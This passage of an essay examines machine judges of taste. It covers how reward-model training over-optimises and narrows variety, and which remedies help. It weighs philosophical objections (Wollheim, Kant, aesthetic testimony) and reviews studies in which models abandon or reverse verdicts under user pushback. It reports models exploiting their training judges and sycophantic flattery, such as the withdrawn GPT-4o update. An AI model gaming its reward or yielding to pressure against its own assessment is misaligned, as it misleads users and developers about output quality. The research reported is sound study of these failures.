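Training can also reduce variety, even if the judge never makes a mistake. A judge usually scores one output at a time, so it can't penalise the hundredth product description for opening just like the other ninety-nine. Each description may be good, but a customer who reads several will be bored.

The arithmetic of reward makes this likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to open an essay with an anecdote, which scores 1.0, or with a question, which scores 0.9. If training does nothing except raise the average score, the best strategy is to open with an anecdote every time. Stiennon and colleagues' penalty for drift softens this. At the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of the two openings are e^(0.1 ÷ β) to 1:

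| β | Anecdote | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |

A difference of a tenth of a point in score may be smaller than the judge's error, or may mean only that slightly more raters like anecdotes. Without a penalty, training on that difference removes every question from the model's essays.

Yang and colleagues saw something similar late in training, when their medical model's answers began to follow nearly the same template. Written criteria can have the same effect. For example, the phrase "museum quality" made Claude's web pages look more alike.

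To notice the loss, a developer has to judge many outputs together. Automatic measures of similarity aren't enough, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that one such measure often counted answers with different ideas as alike. A developer could instead ask people to read twenty outputs in a row and say whether they would want to read another.

### What helps

Limiting how far a model drifts from its starting point preserves some variety and stops training before the worst over-optimisation, but it also holds back real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift acted much like stopping training early and gave no better quality for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the quality of medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning.

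Stopping training early is easy if the developer knows when to stop. The training judge's score doesn't show when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a promising signal of when to stop. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. While that likelihood rises, the model is still absorbing the rubric's requirements. In every run, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It couldn't reveal a fault in the rubric, though, since it measures only how well the model has absorbed that rubric.

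If several judges make different mistakes, an output that fools one may not fool the others, so their average score is harder to exploit. But averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share, as with human raters. Aouad and colleagues cite a study that found, according to its title, that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Yang and colleagues get some of the same benefit from one judge by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. For their largest model, this raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by one to two points on medical questions and by about seven on science questions. The science scores still fell at least 16 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

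**Better rubrics.** A developer can also repair the rubric before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped related criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met all of them. It also added conditions that cancel a group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but it remained below the untrained model's 54.1. The method also relies on the judge to check several requirements at once, the task on which Mahmoud and colleagues' judges made mistakes most often.

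People can rate new outputs as training produces them, including those that exploit the judge. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player, for example, learned badly when all the comparisons came from early play. Aouad and colleagues' discouraging law covers only comparisons collected in advance, so those collected during training may help more. But if people like being flattered, asking them more often will make the flattery worse. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

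Of these remedies, rewarding quality and working function together has the clearest evidence, at least for code. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the smallest model produced code that both worked and had no defects 29% of the time with the joint reward, and no more than 8% with either reward alone. If a developer averages the two parts of the reward equally, an empty file that runs without an error earns half the points because it has no defects, as much as a working function with one defect. If she multiplies the two parts, the empty file earns nothing.

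Passing tests is still only a minimum standard for code. Kadam found that some techniques for revising code to satisfy an inspecting program reduced correctness on hidden tests by up to ten percentage points, even though they kept only revisions that passed the public tests.

**A judge separate from the maker.** Anthropic's engineer found it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator sceptical of its own work. A judge that takes no part in training is also the best way to discover that the training judge has failed, and the 2026 studies used one to do so. This judge should come from a different family of models or, better still, be a person. In the citation study, however, only other models compared the trained generator's research ideas.

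A separate judge becomes less independent the more a developer consults it. If she trains forty versions of a model and releases the one this judge scores highest, she is also selecting for its errors. She can hold back some human raters until the end and let them block a release. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off could have done this, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on such evidence even when the measurements look good.

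## Does a judge have to experience what it judges?

The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were reporting their reactions to it. A machine judge may have no reactions to report. Some philosophers and critics think a judge without reactions is disqualified, however often its verdicts match a person's, because judging a poem or a photograph means responding to it.

### Wollheim's acquaintance principle

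In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim named an idea that he took to be widely accepted already. His acquaintance principle holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects," and that people can hardly ever pass them on to one another. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, restates the principle as a condition on beliefs. Applied to a machine, the argument runs:

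1. A belief about an object's aesthetic qualities is legitimate only if the believer has experienced the object.
2. A machine judge has not experienced the object.
3. So its verdict is not a legitimate aesthetic judgement.

Many machines pass this test if "experienced" means having access to the thing itself. NIMA receives the photograph rather than a description of it, and a model that reads the postage fix is better placed to judge it than a maintainer who has only heard Tom talk about it. But if "experienced" means having a felt response, a machine that feels nothing fails.

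Hopkins also considers a stricter version, in which the believer must grasp through the experience that the belief is true. This rules out someone who looks at a vase and then deduces its elegance from a rule. A reward model that weighs features looks much like that person.

But the principle needs exceptions even for people. We judge buildings we have seen only in photographs. Someone who has seen an elegant vase can infer that another vase that looks exactly like it is elegant too. People planning a room judge combinations of furniture they have only pictured. Hopkins once thought that people could savour a beautiful thing by picturing it. By 2006 he doubted this, but he still accepted that they could judge it that way. This supports the case for machine judgement a little, because it allows for judging a thing without enjoying it, though the person planning the room has presumably enjoyed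 other rooms.

Philosophers still disagree about the acquaintance principle. Paisley Livingston's *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (2003) surveys the challenges to it. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* defends a qualified version, and Tooming (2026) calls its interpretation "highly contentious." Given this disagreement, the principle can't settle by itself what a machine is entitled to judge.

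### Kant's young poet

Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public and his friends think. He may change it to please them because he wants recognition, but he does so against his own judgement. Only later, when practice has sharpened that judgement, does he give up his old opinion of his own accord. Similarly, a hundred voices praising a building can make someone who dislikes it wonder whether he has seen enough buildings, but they can't prove to him that it's beautiful. The argument against a machine is then:

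1. A judgement of taste must rest on the judge's own response and not on other people's verdicts.
2. A reward model's scores rest on other people's verdicts.
3. So a reward model does not make judgements of taste.

A reward model fails this requirement by design. But human critics also learn from other people's verdicts, and Kant says they should. He thinks taste, more than any other ability, needs examples, especially of work that people have long admired. He distinguishes between imitating a predecessor and drawing on the predecessor's sources. A student who hears that Homer is great can read Homer and find out why, or disagree.

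A reward model can score a new photograph that nobody has voted on, so it isn't just counting votes either. It can also average out one voter's unreliable votes. But nothing in its training would lead it to treat all the voters as wrong, whereas the poet might decide that they were, and might be right.

### Taking a critic's word

Suppose the editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made, and gives no reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills, who devised the example, thinks it would be odd for Evelyn simply to take his word and form a confident opinion that the film is excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls philosophers who reject such beliefs pessimists. Optimists think that the beliefs can be legitimate under the right conditions. For a machine's score, the pessimists' argument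 would be:

1. Nobody may form an aesthetic belief on someone else's bare word.
2. A machine's score, without reasons, is a bare word.
3. So nobody may conclude from the score alone that a film is good.

This argument restricts the editor's readers as much as it restricts whoever receives the machine's score. It counts more heavily against the machine only if the machine's judgements are less reliable or harder to check. Aaron Meskin thinks people's testimony about art is often unreliable because of snobbery and poor education, while Rebecca Wallbank thinks the main trouble is that we can't tell how reliable it is. A machine's record may be easier to check than a person's. Evelyn could compare its scores with her own verdicts on 200 films. A close match would show that the machine shares her taste, which is enough for choosing what to watch, though it wouldn't show that her taste is good.

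Other pessimists accept that Evelyn might learn something true from the editor, but think she would lose something more valuable. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the essayist Celine Nguyen) compares deferring to testimony with taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, because he thinks the point of aesthetic life is to form judgements, not to get them right. Optimists reply that Evelyn can believe the editor and still watch the film. People spend money and time on critics' recommendations, which would be strange if a critic's word were worthless.

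In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they say can justify the reader's own judgement. Hopkins gives the traditional answer, that critics help people see for themselves. Priya does this when she points to the useless fourth condition. A machine could point to it too, and a reader who then looked at the code would be judging it for herself, whether or not the machine had experienced anything.

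### Refusal, practice and selection

Recent essays about AI and taste rely less on philosophy and more on how people and products behave. One of November 2026 in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, defines taste mainly by what it rejects. Its examples are great writers who couldn't stand each other's work. Tolstoy felt repulsion and tedium when he read *Hamlet* and *Macbeth*, and rereading Shakespeare over the years only made him more certain. Few companies would want to sell a chatbot like that:

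1. To have taste is to reject most things and not give way when someone objects.
2. Companies sell AI products by making them agreeable to everyone.
3. So AI products won't have taste while companies sell them this way.

The essay concedes that the obstacle is commercial and that machines aren't inherently incapable of taste. One reader reasonably objected that the essay had therefore shown how to give a machine taste, which is to let it be opinionated. The commercial obstacle also applies much more to chatbots than to machine judges. A judge used in training can reject thousands of outputs without offending a customer, and Anthropic's engineer made one stricter by rewriting its instructions.

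Strictness alone proves little about a judge, since a program that declines every pull request is stricter than Tolstoy was. It is harder to hold to a judgement when someone argues against it. The essay's author showed a draft to the language model Fable 5.2, which raised five criticisms and withdrew them all once the author argued back. This was only one conversation, and the model was right to withdraw the criticisms if they were as weak as the author says.

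Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, argues that taste in a craft has to come from practising it. Someone tries a thing she expects to like, finds that she doesn't, has a lucky accident, and gradually forms preferences around what she can and can't do. The essay addresses people who hope to direct language models by taste alone, but its premise also counts against the models:

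1. Taste in a craft comes from practising it and discovering what one likes.
2. A language model has only absorbed the average of other people's practice.
3. So it lacks taste of its own.

Lemmer-Webber concedes that Steve Jobs and the music producer Rick Rubin had strong taste without being practitioners, but says they were choosing among practitioners who had exceptional taste. That may explain their good results, but not where they got their own taste.

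Models trained by reinforcement learning also learn from their own attempts, so it is too simple to say that they have only absorbed averages. Christiano and colleagues' robot practised its backflip, failed and tried again, although a person judged the attempts. Programmers also learn through practice how much trouble bad code causes. A model that had to repair hundreds of tangled functions, and was penalised in training for the bugs it introduced, would have had something like Tom's lost afternoon.

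Lemmer-Webber's other claim is more worrying for anyone who measures machines against people. A blogger who had read and worked with language models every day for a year had begun writing in their cadence without deciding to. This is one person's account, but if the same thing happens to raters, machines and people will agree more often because people's taste has changed, not because the machines have improved.

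Nguyen's *Asterisk* essay of August 2026, which quotes Weatherby, begins with the case for machine judgement. As a teenager, Nguyen learned to tell one style from another by scrolling through thousands of posters, fashion scans and websites. Teachers and colleagues later corrected her work. She says this sounds just like pre-training on a large collection of images followed by human feedback, and asks what distinguishes her from a model.

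She answers that selection seems to matter more than scale. She estimates that Anthropic's models have trained on at least 482,460 books, but she still prefers Lydia Davis's short stories to theirs, even though Davis has almost certainly read fewer. People also learn from things that look irrelevant. Nguyen, for example, always orders cardamom pastries in cafés because a former girlfriend used to bake them on Saturday mornings.

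The comparison with Davis is about the ability to write, though, and plenty of people who couldn't write like Davis can tell that she writes well. The pastry explains how Nguyen acquired her taste, but not why it would be better than a machine's. It does show why a general judge would struggle to predict her judgements, since no collection of other people's ratings includes those Saturday mornings.

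Nguyen also cites Hannah Arendt, who read Kant as saying that a person judges beauty by comparing her own reaction with the reactions she imagines others would have, and then tries to persuade them. Jury learning, in which a program predicts how each of many raters would vote, automates the step of imagining others' reactions. But if the program feels nothing, it has no reaction of its own to compare with theirs.

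### Right verdicts without the experience

A verdict can be correct and useful whatever produced it. If a sensor had detected the iron in Hume's cask of wine, finding the key would have confirmed its verdict, just as it confirmed the verdict of Sancho's kinsman. This is less straightforward when a verdict is partly about how people respond, such as when someone calls a painting harrowing. But a judge can predict a response without having it, just as a doctor can know that an injection will hurt a patient without feeling the pain.

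Fairly simple features of a picture can predict some of what people like. In a 2021 study by Iigaya and colleagues, people rated how much they liked works of art on a four-point scale. According to Zhang and Kreiman's *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, the researchers first predicted the ratings from 13 features chosen by hand, such as hue, contrast and whether the picture contained people. They then took a neural network trained to recognise objects in about a million photographs and adjusted only its last layers to fit the ratings. This network also predicted liking, and it had captured the 13 features although the researchers had not supplied them.

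Some of these responses may not depend on education. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* links measurements of colour and pattern both to adults' liking for art and to the preferences of infants, who haven't been taught anything about art.

However, the same feature can matter for one kind of thing and not for another. In *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, people preferred more saturated colours in faces but not in fractal images or snacks, while hue mattered only for fractals. Sibley similarly pointed out that colours that help one painting can spoil another. *Beauty in abstract paintings* found groups of viewers with different preferences. It also notes that knowing about the artist and the style affects what people find beautiful, and a judge that sees only pixels doesn't have that knowledge.

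Iigaya's network is therefore good evidence that some of what people like can be predicted without sharing their experience. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could replace a critic and, as Zhang and Kreiman point out, the network still needed people to supply the examples.

### Does the verdict hold under pushback?

Researchers can test one part of the argument from refusal by challenging a model's verdict and seeing whether it changes. This is worth checking because training on users' approval can reward a model for backing down.

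This is easiest when there is a right answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive changes (right to wrong) from progressive ones (wrong to right). *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put five kinds of pressure on five models that can read images. When pressure was repeated, the most effective kind, labelled "statement," produced sycophantic answers 51.7% of the time. Appeals to authority were stronger than social pressure at first, but weaker over several turns.

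There is no answer key for a logo or a poem to show whether a model that changes its verdict has gone from right to wrong. One solution is to compare the verdict a model reaches on its own with the one it gives the person concerned. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using posts from people who asked whether they had behaved badly. When replying to the user, the models changed their verdicts from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" significantly more often than the reverse. If their initial verdicts had been evenly balanced, random inconsistency would have produced about as many changes in each direction. On unpopular opinions, the models tended to move to partial agreement. They resembled Kant's poet when he alters his poem to please the public, though nobody knows whether the models had judgements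 of their own to go against.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that model judges' verdicts were highly stable when researchers repeated a question or asked it again in neutral terms, but that challenging the judges in conversation could reverse many of the same verdicts. These reversals could affect how well the judges agreed with people and how they ranked other models. The judges' stated confidence didn't indicate which verdicts could be reversed.

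Changing a verdict isn't always a fault, as Priya's response to Tom's argument showed. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) helps separate changes made for a good reason from changes made under mere pressure. It presents a model with the same opposing answer either as a user's rebuttal or beside the model's own answer in a neutral comparison. If the model sides with the opposing answer only when a user argues for it, it is responding to the conversation rather than to the answer's content.

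*FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier work on sycophancy for not separating sympathy with a user's concern from endorsement of an unsupported claim. An assistant that says "I can see why you're proud of this logo" hasn't changed its verdict. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the grading model therefore records only what the assistant committed to at the start and at a later turn, rather than deciding whether a reply is sycophantic. The researchers then calculate the rates from those records.

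Even those records contain some noise. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had one model label 300 conversations about opinions twice, with differently worded instructions. The labels matched in 275 (92%) of the 299 conversations that received valid labels both times. The mismatches seemed to come from conversations that were ambiguous anyway.

A machine should also face the same challenges as people before anyone concludes that it gives in too easily. The NeurIPS reviewers conceded in only 7% of their replies that the other committee had been right. They gave in less often than the models in these studies, but some may have been stubborn.

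### When the experience matters

A judge that keeps its verdict in the face of every bad argument may still enjoy nothing. If two machines gave the same verdict on every photograph and defended it in the same words, no test of their verdicts could show that one enjoyed photographs and the other didn't. The sentence "I loved this film" is poor evidence of enjoyment when it comes from a system trained on the writing of people who loved films. Zhang and Kreiman imagine a future model that grows up with toys and Disney films and develops preferences without learning them from rated examples. Such a model would come closer to meeting Kant's demand for independence, but its preferences still wouldn't show that it felt anything.

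Whether a machine experiences what it judges hardly matters for sorting. A photographer who wants the sharpest 200 of 5,000 wedding pictures needs a machine that picks the ones she would have picked. If it does, she has no reason to ask whether it felt anything about them.

In code review, a reviewer's experience matters as evidence. When Priya reads the postage fix twice and still can't explain the fourth condition, her confusion suggests that next year's newcomer will be confused too. A machine that can trace all six conditions at once doesn't have that evidence, so it has to predict other people's confusion. It can learn to do this from records of where programmers got stuck, even if it is never confused itself.

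An adviser has to be honest about where the advice comes from. Most people would find it odd if someone called *Guernica* harrowing and then admitted they had never seen it, because the remark sounds like a report of an experience. A machine that recommends a novel can avoid implying such an experience by telling the reader that people who liked her last three books also liked this one. It also must not soften its verdict on her own novel because she clearly hopes for praise.

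Criticism as an art is different because readers often want the critic's experience as well as the verdict. A machine can do real criticism by pointing out a pattern in *Hamlet* that readers then see for themselves. But Tolstoy's complaint of repulsion and tedium interests people because he felt them. If a machine that felt nothing made the same complaint, its claim to have those feelings would be false, even if every weakness it found in the play was really there.
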